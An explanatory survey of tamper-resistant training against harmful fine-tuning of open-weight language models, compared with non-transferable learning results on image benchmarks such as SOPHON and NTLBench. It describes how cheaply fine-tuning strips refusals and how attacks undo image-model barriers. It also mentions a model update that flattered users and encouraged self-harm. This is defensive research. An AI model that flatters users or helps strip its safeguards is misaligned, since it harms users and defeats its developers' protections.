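# Tamper-resistant training and unseen harmful domains: language models compared with image benchmarks

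## What is tamper-resistant training, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Tamper-resistant training prepares a language model before its release so that nobody can easily train it to be harmful afterwards. Researchers also call it immunisation, and it is fairly similar to vaccination. The developer exposes the model to a sample of harmful material and hopes that the protection will extend to material outside the sample. The question of generalisation is how different the new material can be before the protection fails.

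A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights in a long first round of training on an enormous body of text, then adjust them in a much smaller second round called fine-tuning. At each step of fine-tuning, a computer takes a new small batch of prompts paired with the desired answers and calculates the loss, a measure of how improbable those answers are under the model. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

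Refusals also come from fine-tuning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. After enough such pairs, a model that could explain how to steal from a cash register refuses to do so, although nothing in the method deletes that knowledge.

A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, so besides training it to refuse harmful requests, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm,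 OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

This matters in 2026 because open-weight models follow closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

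### Why harmful fine-tuning works

Harmful fine-tuning uses the same procedure with the opposite answers. Someone downloads the weights, collects questions that the model refuses, pairs each with an answer that complies, and trains the model on the pairs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) surveys the early attacks, which needed little data or money. One used 100 question-answer pairs and worked on eight models. Others brought the refusal rates of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models close to zero for under $200. With GPT-4, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, 15 harmful examples were enough, and so were 100 harmless ones.

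People also do this outside laboratories. In February 2024 Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and got 267 results for "uncensored" and 43 for "toxic", though they found no model explicitly trained for fraud or other crime. Two years later Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards.

Part of the explanation is that refusal training changes so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how far safety training had moved the probabilities of Llama and Gemma models at each token of harmful answers. It used KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and found much larger distances at the first few tokens than at later ones. Refusals tend to open with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a model that has learned to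 open that way has learned most of what it needs to look safe. Changing the probabilities of a few opening tokens is therefore enough to make the model give a harmful answer it could already produce. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) attributes the same weakness to most current safety-training methods. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful internally while it complies, which suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separable.

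But some attacks have to do more than remove refusals. If the model never learned the harmful skill, the attacker has to teach it, which presumably takes more data and more training steps. Rosati and colleagues want a defence to cover both cases.

### The threat model and the four conditions

Their framework starts from a threat model, a set of assumptions about who attacks and with what. It assumes the attacker has the model's weights, plenty of harmful data and full control over the training procedure. The attacker is limited only by an attack budget of steps, examples and computation, which is well below what it would take to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender can act only once, before release, and never sees the attacker's data.

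Some notation helps here. Let U be the undefended model and M the immunised one, and let a subscript count the steps of harmful fine-tuning, so that M₀ is the model on release day and Mₜ is the same model t steps later. H is the harmful data, made of prompts x and harmful answers y. The attacker looks for the weights that minimise

average of loss(M(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in H.

Let f be the harmfulness score that a classifier or judge gives the model's answers, and let φ be the highest score the defender will accept. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting φ to the original safety-trained model's score before any attack. They also mention a looser threshold, which requires only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they do not regard meeting it as a real defence.

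Resistance, the first of their conditions, comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that harmful fine-tuning never succeeds, however long it goes on:

f(Mₜ, H) ≤ φ for every t.

Weak resistance means that it succeeds too late to be affordable. Call T(M) the last safe step, the largest t such that the score has stayed at or below φ at every step up to t. If B is the attack budget in steps, weak resistance requires

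T(M) ≥ B.

The published formula can be misread as a limit on the highest harmfulness score, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. Rosati and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that block unauthorised changes to the weights as a route to strong resistance. For other methods, weak resistance is the realistic aim. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards.

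Resistance alone would be easy to get, since a ruined model is perfectly resistant. Hence stability: on release day the immunised model should do harmless work about as well as the undefended one. With g for a measure of capability and R for a reference set of harmless tasks,

g(M₀, R) ≈ g(U₀, R).

To define generalisation, we split H into an immunisation set and an attack set that share no examples. The defender builds M using only the immunisation set, and M must then resist fine-tuning on the attack set. Formally, this is the resistance formula with the attack set in place of H.

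Trainability, which Rosati and colleagues treat as optional, means that people can still adapt the model to harmless uses. If U reaches a given performance on a new harmless task K after t₂ steps of training on K, and M reaches about the same performance after t₁ steps, then

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. They have a practical reason for wanting this. If a defence blocks all further training, plenty of people with no bad intentions will have a motive to break it. In the first preprint they left open whether strong resistance is possible at all in a model that can still learn other things.

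An invented example shows how the conditions fit together. A judge rates answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the defender sets the threshold φ at 2. Both models start at 1.2. Trained on the same harmful data with the same settings, the undefended model crosses the threshold after 50 steps and the defended one after 2,000, so T(U) = 50 and T(M) = 2,000, a fortyfold delay. The defended model is weakly resistant against a budget of 1,000 steps, but not against one of 5,000. It isn't strongly resistant, because it eventually crossed the threshold. It meets the stability condition because it scores 59% on a general knowledge test where the undefended model scores 60%. With ε = 50, it also meets the trainability condition, because it learns a harmless translation task in 320 steps where the undefended model needs 300. An attacker then uses a different kind of harmful data. The undefended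 model again crosses the threshold after 50 steps, but the defended one now crosses after 60, so its resistance didn't generalise to the new data.

An attack that is forty times longer can still cost very little. If a step takes one second on a rented processor at $3 an hour, the cost rises from about four cents to $1.67. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps against real defences may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best methods last around several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because the figures are in different units (300 steps with 32 examples each make 9,600 examples). It therefore helps to know how many examples a step contains before comparing two budgets.

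Rosati and colleagues also ran their own demonstration, with mixed results. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small safety-trained model, and harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset that covers many categories of harm. They immunised the model by training it to make refusals more probable and the harmful answers less probable. GPT-4 judged the model's answers on the 1-to-5 scale, and φ was 1.22, the model's average before any attack. After 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the immunised model still scored 1.22.

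By that point, however, when asked about clogging a toilet, the model answered in disconnected words. The judge's scale had no separate mark for gibberish, so such an answer would count as harmless. The model could also no longer learn a harmless task (turning sentences about video games into structured records), even though its loss on ordinary text had held steady after immunisation. Rosati and colleagues also report that learning rates above the one they chose, which shift the weights more at each step, led to harmful behaviour. They present the exercise only to illustrate how to measure the conditions, and conclude that this defence is not a viable baseline.

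### Four sizes of shift

Rosati and colleagues distinguish in-domain generalisation, which is resistance to unseen examples from a domain the defender sampled, from cross-domain generalisation, which is resistance to fine-tuning on a domain the defender did not sample. A domain is a body of data with a common source, task or subject. Unsampled domains range from a neighbouring topic in the same file to a different activity altogether, so it helps to separate four distances between the immunisation set and the attack set.

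| Shift | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Dataset, harm categories and task | Immunise on some BeaverTails pairs, attack with others |
| New harm category | Dataset and task | Immunise without the animal-abuse pairs, attack with them |
| New dataset | Task | Immunise on BeaverTails, attack with harmful questions and answers that another team collected |
| New task | Little beyond the fact of being harmful | Immunise on toxic text continuation, attack with harmful question answering |

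Only the top row is in-domain. The 75-step demonstration was meant to belong there but may not quite qualify, because the attack seems to have reused the examples from the immunisation. The training set had 300 examples, which make exactly 75 steps at four to a batch. The 80 test questions were new.

The new-category row is a borderline case. Rosati and colleagues propose leaving out a category as a modest test of cross-domain generalisation, yet they call the category a "sub-domain" of harmful question answering. Leaving one out tests a change of subject but not of style, because the left-out pairs come from the same dataset and have much the same phrasing and answer length. A defence that depended on those surface features would pass too. A new dataset changes the surface features, but the subjects may well overlap, since two collections of harmful questions will both have something on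 theft. The order of the rows is therefore rough, and a defence could conceivably survive a new dataset and fail on a new category.

The distinction between subject and style also matters for an older technique, non-transferable learning, which trains a network to work on one domain and fail on another. Rosati and colleagues named it as a possible route to immunisation in their first preprint. Its inventors tested it on small image datasets, where the forbidden domain showed the same objects in another style.

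The defender's immunisation set will always have gaps. Rosati and colleagues observe that validated datasets exist mainly for harmful question answering and toxic text. Data on fraud is hard to come by and risky to create, because it could help fraudsters. The first preprint raises the possibility that datasets on self-harm and on illegal activity share some underlying properties of harm in general, so that immunisation against one helps against the other. This seems most plausible where the attack only removes refusals, because the attack changes the same few opening tokens whatever the question is about. It seems less plausible where the attack teaches a skill. The preprint's test case is whether immunisation on hate speech would protect against training for phishing, and it is not obvious what hate speech and phishing have in common.

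### New harms and new attack methods

All four shifts change the data but not the attack method. An attacker can also keep the same harmful examples and change the method, for example by using a different learning rate or optimiser (the rule for updating the weights from the loss), or by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Some methods involve no fine-tuning, such as pruning, which deletes some of the weights, or merging the model with another one. Resistance to new methods is a separate property from resistance to new data, and a defence may have one without the other.

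It is also scarce. Casper and colleagues note that existing defences that train against simulated attacks each cover only a narrow class of attacks, and that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering fail against others. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing such defences, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and criticises earlier studies for differing in their attacks, threat models and metrics.

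Published results are hard to use as evidence on unseen harms when an attack changes both the training data and the training method. Suppose one team trains a model to resist ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text, and a second team breaks the defence in 60 steps by training added parameters on harmful questions. The defence may have failed because of the new data, the new method, or both, and the result doesn't show which. To measure generalisation across harms, an experimenter has to keep the method fixed while changing the data. They also have to run each attack on an undefended model, because some harmful domains are slower to learn than others even without a defence.

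## What did the digit, CIFAR10, STL10 and VisDA tests measure?

Non-transferable learning began as a way to protect intellectual property. A good image classifier is expensive to train, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to let its owner control which data it works on. The model would classify authorised pictures accurately but do little better than guess on others. They suggest that a company such as Meta could also train a recommendation system on data from adults and prevent it from working for teenagers. Rosati and colleagues describe defence against harmful fine-tuning as a version of the same programme, limited to harmful domains and to attacks by training.

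### The loss

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Wang and colleagues treat the network as two parts: a feature extractor Φ, which turns the picture into a long list of numbers called its representation, and a classifier Ω, which turns the representation into label probabilities. The source domain is the data on which the model should work, and the target domain is the data on which it should fail. The developer trains the model to fail using pictures called the auxiliary domain. Sometimes these pictures come from the target domain, and sometimes the developer has to create them.

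Researchers usually want the representation to ignore where a picture came from, so that a model that learned to read digits on envelopes can also read them on house fronts. Wang and colleagues want the reverse. Let x be the picture, y its label, z its representation and n the domain it came from, and let I(a; b) be the mutual information of a and b, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The aim is to raise I(z; n), and the starting point is the inequality

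I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n).

The inequality holds because the label y and the domain n affect the representation z only through the picture x, so z can't contain more information about y and n together than it contains about x. If z contains less information about the label, it can contain more about the domain. But I(z; n) doesn't have to rise, so the inequality motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

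The simplest loss in this spirit is

L_S − min(β, α·L_A).

L_S is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true labels on the source domain, and L_A is the same quantity on the auxiliary domain. Training lowers the total loss, which makes the model more accurate on the source domain and less accurate on the auxiliary domain. The factor α (0.1 in the experiments) sets how much the auxiliary errors count. The cap β (1.0) limits how much they can lower the loss, because they could otherwise dominate training.

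Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in this version. Training might change only Ω and leave Φ representing the two domains in much the same way. Somebody could then repair the model easily by fine-tuning Ω on a small number of labelled target pictures. So they added a term for the distance between the two sets of representations:

L = L_S − min(β, α·L_A·L_dis), with L_dis = min(β′, α′·MMD).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how different two collections of points are. It starts from a similarity between two representations z and z′, exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 when they coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. Then

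MMD = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the auxiliary domain − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the two domains have identical representations, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If each domain forms a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, the MMD approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. In practice, Wang and colleagues combined several versions of this similarity, some of which fall off faster with distance than others. As before, α′ is a scaling factor of 0.1 and β′ is a cap of 1.0.

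The new term multiplies L_A, so errors on the auxiliary domain lower the loss only when the two sets of representations differ. With the published settings, an auxiliary error of 10 lowers the loss by 0.02 if the MMD is 0.2, and by 0.16 if the MMD is 1.6.

*Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a rival method, describes what this kind of training exploits. Two domains that share a task also share semantic features, such as the shape of a digit, but differ in style features, such as texture, brightness, perspective and background. Recognition normally relies mostly on shape. A model that also depends on the style of its source domain will mislabel a legible digit in another style.

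### Known and unknown targets

In the target-specified version, the developer uses labelled pictures from the target domain as the auxiliary domain. This is the easier case because the model trains on pictures from the same domain it has to fail on.

In the source-only version, the developer has no target data and must generate substitutes. Wang and colleagues do this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes pictures from random noise and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Both networks first train on the source domain until the generator can produce convincing source pictures with any requested label. The developer then freezes the discriminator and trains the generator further, until the MMD between its pictures and the source pictures increases to a set value.

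The generator also incurs a penalty whenever the discriminator can no longer recognise the requested label, because otherwise the pictures would become meaningless. Wang and colleagues used five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5, and four directions for each, which gave twenty batches of stand-ins. They obtained the directions by freezing more and more of the generator.

The penalty keeps a stand-in for a 7 recognisable as a 7, so the stand-ins prepare the model for unfamiliar styles of the same ten digits. The procedure does not produce unfamiliar kinds of object.

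### The pictures

The five digit sets all have the labels 0 to 9. MNIST contains handwritten digits, USPS contains digits that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes, and SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View. MNIST-M puts the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D contains synthetic digits on noisy, complicated backgrounds.

CIFAR10 and STL10 are collections of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has ten classes, and they share all but one, which is frogs in CIFAR10 and monkeys in STL10. Wang and colleagues say they prepared the data as French, Mackiewicz and Fisher did in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017), which removed the frog and monkey classes and shrank the STL10 pictures from 96 × 96 pixels to CIFAR10's 32 × 32. If they followed this method exactly, their test had nine classes, which *Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling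 for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2018) lists as plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, horse, ship and truck.

VisDA has twelve classes, including buses, knives and skateboards. One part contains computer renderings of 3D models, and the other contains real photographs. Wang and colleagues used the renderings as the source and the photographs as the target.

The tests used 8,000 source pictures and 8,000 auxiliary pictures for training and 1,000 pictures for testing, and the results were averaged over three runs. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

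### Results with a known target

For each pair of digit sets, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the source and measured its accuracy on the target, then did the same with a non-transferable model. The table gives results for some of the twenty pairs, in per cent. The last row averages the published figures for all twenty.

| Source → target | Ordinary training | Target known | Target unknown |
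|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 86.4 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 33.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| USPS → SVHN | 26.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| MNIST-M → MNIST | 97.0 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
| MNIST-M → SYN-D | 45.5 | 10.2 | 20.1 |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 60.4 | 10.7 | 39.2 |
| Average of all 20 pairs | 54.1 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

When the target was known, accuracy on it fell below 15% in nineteen of the twenty pairs. The exception was MNIST-M to SVHN, at 19.1%. Accuracy on the source dropped by only 1.0% to 2.3% of its original value. Results on photographs were similar. A model with STL10 as its source and CIFAR10 as its known target scored 85.4% on STL10 and 9.4% on CIFAR10. On the VisDA photographs, a VGG-19 network scored 45.2% after ordinary training and 8.9% after target-specified training.

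Wang and colleagues summarise the known-target results as an average relative drop of about 80%. That figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because a model that guesses among ten equally common labels is still right 10% of the time. If a is the accuracy after ordinary training and c is the chance level, a model that falls exactly to chance has a relative drop of

1 − c/a.

For MNIST to USPS, the largest possible drop is 1 − 10/86.4, or 88%, and the actual drop was 83%. For USPS to SVHN, the limit is 63%, because ordinary training reached only 26.8% accuracy. For the average pair, the limit is about 82%. An average drop of 80% is therefore nearly as large as the test allows, and does not mean that a fifth of the ability survived.

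If b is the accuracy of the non-transferable model, a better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears,

(a − b)/(a − c).

On the twenty-pair averages this comes to about 98%.

The chance level is approximate, because a model can score below it by being systematically wrong, as in the USPS to SVHN row, and the labels may not be equally common. With MNIST as the source, accuracy on USPS stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% in every setting of α and α′ that Wang and colleagues tried. This pattern suggests that the model gave every picture the same digit, one that makes up about a seventh of the test set, but that is only a guess.

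In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) independently repeated the known-target experiment with their own settings. Average target accuracy fell from 56.0% to 12.2% on the digit sets, from 65.7% to 9.9% on CIFAR10 and STL10, and from 37.7% to 10.9% on VisDA.

They also tested the method on image collections they describe as more complex, where it did much worse. On Office-Home, target accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, it fell from 9.9% to 1.4%, but source accuracy also collapsed, from 45.6% to 7.6%, so the model was no longer useful. The near-perfect results on digits are therefore partly due to how simple digits are. The developer had target data in all of these tests.

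### Results with an unknown target

The source-only results test generalisation more directly, because training uses no data from the target domain. With each digit set as the source, the average relative drop in accuracy on the other four ranged from 61% to 83%. Averaged over all twenty source-target pairs, accuracy fell by 40.8 percentage points, only slightly less than the 43.1-point drop when the developer knew the target.

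Protection was weaker than average for some pairs. With SYN-D as the source and the target unknown, the model still scored 39.2% on MNIST, down from 60.4%, a loss of only about 42% of its above-chance accuracy. When MNIST was a known target, the corresponding model fell to 10.7%. The method worked well from MNIST to SYN-D even with an unknown target, reducing accuracy from 35.7% to 11.0%. The weaker result from SYN-D to MNIST may have occurred because the generator was trained only on digits with cluttered backgrounds and never produced anything close to MNIST's plain ones. Three other pairs ended at around 20%.

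The settings also mattered more when the target was unknown. Wang and colleagues varied α and α′ between 0.01 and 0.5 and concluded that the method works across the range. Accuracy on the VisDA photographs stayed between 8.7% and 11.3% when they were a known target, but ranged from 14.4% to 32.5% when they were an unknown target. The published settings of 0.1 gave 14.6% in the unknown case, close to the best result. A developer with no target data couldn't measure which setting was best.

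Still, *Model Barrier* reproduced the main finding. It reran source-only training on four of the digit sets, leaving out SYN-D, and found an average relative drop of 75%. The original figures for the same pairs, averaged the same way, give 77%.

The source-only model succeeds partly because it can fail on everything outside its one authorised domain, so it only has to recognise that domain. A general-purpose language model can't use this solution because it has to keep working for almost every harmless use.

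### The same labels in another style

The source and target had the same labels in all of these tests. For example, the source might show a 7 on an envelope and the target a 7 on a house front, or the source a rendered bus and the target a photographed one. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume shared labels in their basic method, and they chose their nine collections partly because the domains in each have the same labels. This shift most resembles giving a language-model defence a new dataset for the same task, out of the shifts it might face, and it is mild even for that because the subjects also stay the same.

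To test across subjects, the developer could use only the digits 0 to 4 in the auxiliary domain and then see whether the model also failed on house-number pictures of 5 to 9. If it did, the barrier would have spread from some objects to others. The published tests can't show this, because training used all the labels on both sides of the barrier.

Wang and colleagues' method for proving ownership of a model uses two domains that differ slightly in style and not at all in meaning. They made the forbidden domain from the source pictures by adding a fixed amount of red to every pixel in an even row or an even column. A model trained to fail on this pattern scored 98.9% on clean MNIST digits and 10.2% on the same kind of digits with the pattern. An owner who knows the pattern can use this gap in accuracy to prove that a copied model is theirs.

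In their closing remarks, the researchers suggest extending the method to language, perhaps to restrict a language model to certain tasks, but add that for inputs other than images, generating the auxiliary data "would require different methods and could be challenging". An image generator can gradually change a picture's style while a classifier checks that the digit is still readable. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a sentence, let alone for a category of harm the developer hasn't thought of.

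The first extension to text, Zeng and Lu's *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022), adapted the MMD term to BERT, an early language model, and added a second classifier that learns to tell which domain a text came from. Their method needs the target texts but not their labels, which makes it easier to use. They report about 1% more error on the source on average and a tenfold increase in the measured distance between domains. Source and target again share the same set of labels, and the method wasn't tested on text domains unseen in training.

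### Accuracy without an attack

All the accuracy figures so far come from running a model on target pictures with no further training. They describe M₀, the model at release, whereas the resistance condition is about Mₜ, the model after further training. Rosati and colleagues assume that the model does badly on the harmful domain at release.

Wang and colleagues did attack the models with the red pattern, using six methods that other researchers had developed for removing ownership marks. Four of these fine-tune the model for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on 30% of the training set, one writes a new mark over the old one, and one deletes 70% of the parameters. After the attacks, accuracy on pictures with the pattern was still between 9.1% and 16.3%, which they reasonably take as strong protection against these methods.

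The attacks fine-tuned the protected model on data from the source domain. One method also added pictures from other domains, but labelled them with the protected model's own guesses. None of these tests gave the model forbidden pictures with the correct labels, as an attacker does in harmful fine-tuning, so they did not measure tamper resistance. Hong and colleagues' survey likewise lists the original method as tested against fine-tuning on the source domain but not on the target. This is a little surprising, since the MMD term was added partly out of fear that somebody could repair the model with a few labelled target pictures.

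## Do the image-model barriers survive training on the forbidden domain?

The original barrier does not survive. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning on the forbidden domain, which the first experiments had not done. The team used non-transferable learning to make a classifier for ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, fail on CIFAR10. At release it scored 10.3% on CIFAR10, about chance. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR10 pictures with the correct labels. It scored 11.7% after one epoch, 72.5% after five and 84.4% after twenty, while an undefended model trained the same way ended at 84.8%. The barrier delayed the attacker by a few epochs but made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

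Deng and colleagues point out that the original loss does not include fine-tuning. Their method, SOPHON, builds it into the loss, aiming to make fine-tuning on the forbidden domain take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch, which an attacker can always do instead. This standard is modest for a small image classifier, which takes little effort to train, but it would be very high for a large language model. Rosati and colleagues assume an attack budget well below what training a large language model from scratch would require.

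### Simulating the attack before release

SOPHON alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, the developer copies the model and acts as the attacker, fine-tuning the copy for 50 steps on forbidden pictures. After each step, the developer tests the copy on other pictures from the same domain. If Mₖ is the copy after k steps, the quantity to lower is

γ₁·ℓ(M₁) + γ₂·ℓ(M₂) + … + γ₅₀·ℓ(M₅₀),

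where ℓ is a loss that is low when the copy fails and the γs are weights. The developer then adjusts the original model, not the copy, so that future copies will do worse. An exact calculation would trace the effect of every original weight through all 50 steps, so Deng and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. The second kind of training is ordinary practice on ImageNette, which repairs the damage to the model's proper job. The cycle repeats 800 times.

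Because the developer can't know the attacker's settings, each simulated attack uses a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step), and some copies of the model start with a new final layer. All the attacks use the Adam optimiser.

The obvious choice of ℓ, which makes the model fail by raising the usual classification loss, is unstable. That loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Its gradient with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, so the push gets stronger as the model gets worse, from a size of 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. In Deng and colleagues' trials, this sometimes made the loss fluctuate or become NaN (not a number).

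SOPHON instead lowers a loss that has a minimum. One version is

−log(1 − p),

whose gradient with respect to the same score is p. The push fades to nothing as the model stops giving the correct label any probability. Another version pulls the model towards giving all C labels the same probability, 1/C, and its gradient also vanishes when the model gets there. Deng and colleagues used the two losses more than 200 times without seeing any instability. For image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures, they train the model to output zeros on forbidden pictures.

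The first classification loss needs labels and blocks one task, such as guessing race from a face, while leaving the model able to guess gender. The second needs no labels and should block every classification task on those pictures. This would be a kind of generalisation across tasks, but Deng and colleagues base the claim on the form of the loss. They did not test it by blocking one set of labels and then attacking with another.

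### What SOPHON resisted

The main experiments protected an ImageNette classifier against five datasets in turn. Three contain everyday objects (CIFAR10, STL10, and CINIC, which extends CIFAR10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures), and two contain digits (MNIST and SVHN). The table shows percentage accuracy on the forbidden dataset after 20 epochs.

| Forbidden dataset | New model from scratch | Undefended model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model, fine-tuned |
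|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 |
| CINIC | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| STL10 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 |
| SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to between 96.2% and 97.8%. Accuracy on SVHN was 19.6% in all five runs at every reported epoch after the attack began, so the model was probably predicting the same digit for every image.

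These attacks used a common optimiser called momentum, but other optimisers did better. With Adam, accuracy on CIFAR10 was still 10.0% after ten epochs, but it rose to 23.2% after fifteen and 50.2% after twenty. Seeing this rise, Deng and colleagues trained for another 30 epochs, and accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with a related optimiser, Adadelta. Both figures are higher than a new model reached from scratch. They estimated that the attacker had to train about ten times as long as someone starting from scratch, so SOPHON still met the standard for training time but not for final accuracy.

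The defence trained against Adam, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't explain the Adam result. A more likely reason is that the simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps, while 20 epochs came to 5,000. The image generator's protection against face photographs was also still weakening when the test ended. Its error on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, fell from 0.990 at release to 0.705 after 20 epochs, although a new model's error was much lower, at 0.479.

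The defender had training data from every forbidden domain in the test. Deng and colleagues split each forbidden training set in half and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The attacker's pictures were new, but they came from the same source and had the same labels as the defender's, so the test measures in-domain generalisation. In a review printed with the paper, the conference's programme committee said it was unclear how the results would carry over to "untested/unseen domains".

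The experiments improve on the earlier ones in one respect. ImageNette and the digit sets show different things, so the barrier separated subjects as well as styles. But the defender already had data from the forbidden subject. Five protected classifiers and five forbidden datasets allow 25 attacks, and the published ones are the five in which the defence and the attack use the same forbidden dataset. The other twenty would cover a useful range of distances between the two datasets. For example, a model protected against CIFAR10 could be attacked with CINIC, which overlaps with CIFAR10, then STL10, which has mostly the same classes, and then the digits.

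Such a test would also need to include training on a harmless dataset, because a model that could no longer learn any new pictures would resist all 25 attacks. Deng and colleagues checked that the protected model still recognised ImageNette (stability), but they did not measure whether it could learn new harmless tasks (trainability).

### Fifteen attacks on five methods

Hong and colleagues' survey lists eleven works on non-transferable learning. Only three tested fine-tuning on the target domain in their original papers: SOPHON, ArchLock (which searches for network designs that transfer badly) and NTP (which deletes weights to block transfer). Four others tested fine-tuning on source data, and the remaining four tested neither. Ten of the eleven works concern images. The other, by Zeng and Lu, concerns text classification and did not test fine-tuning.

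Hong and colleagues built a benchmark called NTLBench to compare methods under the same conditions. It supports five methods, fifteen attacks, and nine datasets with more than 116 pairs of domains, but the published attack results come only from CIFAR10 and STL10, which share their labels. In those tests, the attacker can train on 10% of the training set for up to 50 epochs.

Five of the attacks fine-tune the model on source data, and four fine-tune it on correctly labelled target pictures. The other six use source-free domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new domain using unlabelled target pictures and no source data. The table shows the highest target accuracy (%) that each kind of attack reached. An undefended model scores 65.7% on the target without any attack.

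| Method | At release | Source data | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original non-transferable learning | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

CUTI-domain is the method from *Model Barrier*, and CUPI-domain is closely related to it. H-NTL separates a picture's content from its style and trains the model to classify target pictures by style alone.

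The source-data column is the most surprising, because these attackers never use a picture from the forbidden domain. Ordinary fine-tuning on source data did little to four of the five barriers. The high figures all come from TransNTL, an attack that Hong and Liu published earlier with another colleague. They noticed that protected models also fail on slightly altered source pictures, and TransNTL trains the model to treat those like the originals. This also undoes the barrier on the target domain. That result makes sense if the barrier is mainly excessive sensitivity to style, since a model that learns to tolerate small changes of style will tolerate larger ones. The same researchers proposed a defence that trains this tolerance into the model beforehand while keeping the target domain blocked.

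The low figures for labelled target data are harder to believe. CUTI-domain seems to keep target accuracy down to 15.9% against an attacker with labels, but accuracy reaches 63.8% for an attacker without them. An attacker with labels can ignore them, so CUTI-domain can't really be more resistant in the labelled case. Two of the labelled attacks reduced CUTI-domain's accuracy on the source domain from 85% to 13% or less, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the network instead of teaching it the target domain. A more careful attacker would try other settings.

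NTLBench and Deng and colleagues also disagree about which method is stronger. In Deng and colleagues' test, the original method's protection failed completely, while SOPHON stayed near chance against the standard attack. In NTLBench, SOPHON ended with the highest target accuracy of the five methods. The experiments differ in the network, the amount of data and the choice of source domain, so several explanations are possible. SOPHON was already performing poorly before the attacks in NTLBench, with 24.8% accuracy on the target and only 69.5% on the source, where an undefended model scored 88.2%. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs extremely many training epochs, and they gave every method at most 50. Shared labels may also have made the task harder, because the model had to recognise trucks in one dataset while becoming unable to learn them in the other.

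The benchmark's attack table also has no undefended model fine-tuned on the same target data, so it shows that attackers can recover a lot of accuracy, but not how much the barriers slowed them down.

### Immunised image generators

Text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions, are closer to language models in how people misuse them. Someone downloads a general model and fine-tunes it on a few pictures of what its developer tried to exclude. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) proposed immunising such models by finding weights that make this fine-tuning work poorly. They report success against three fine-tuning methods, on artistic styles and on inappropriate content. *GIFT* (2025) covers objects, art styles and sexual or other "not safe for work" material, and reports better resistance than IMMA with less damage to safe content.

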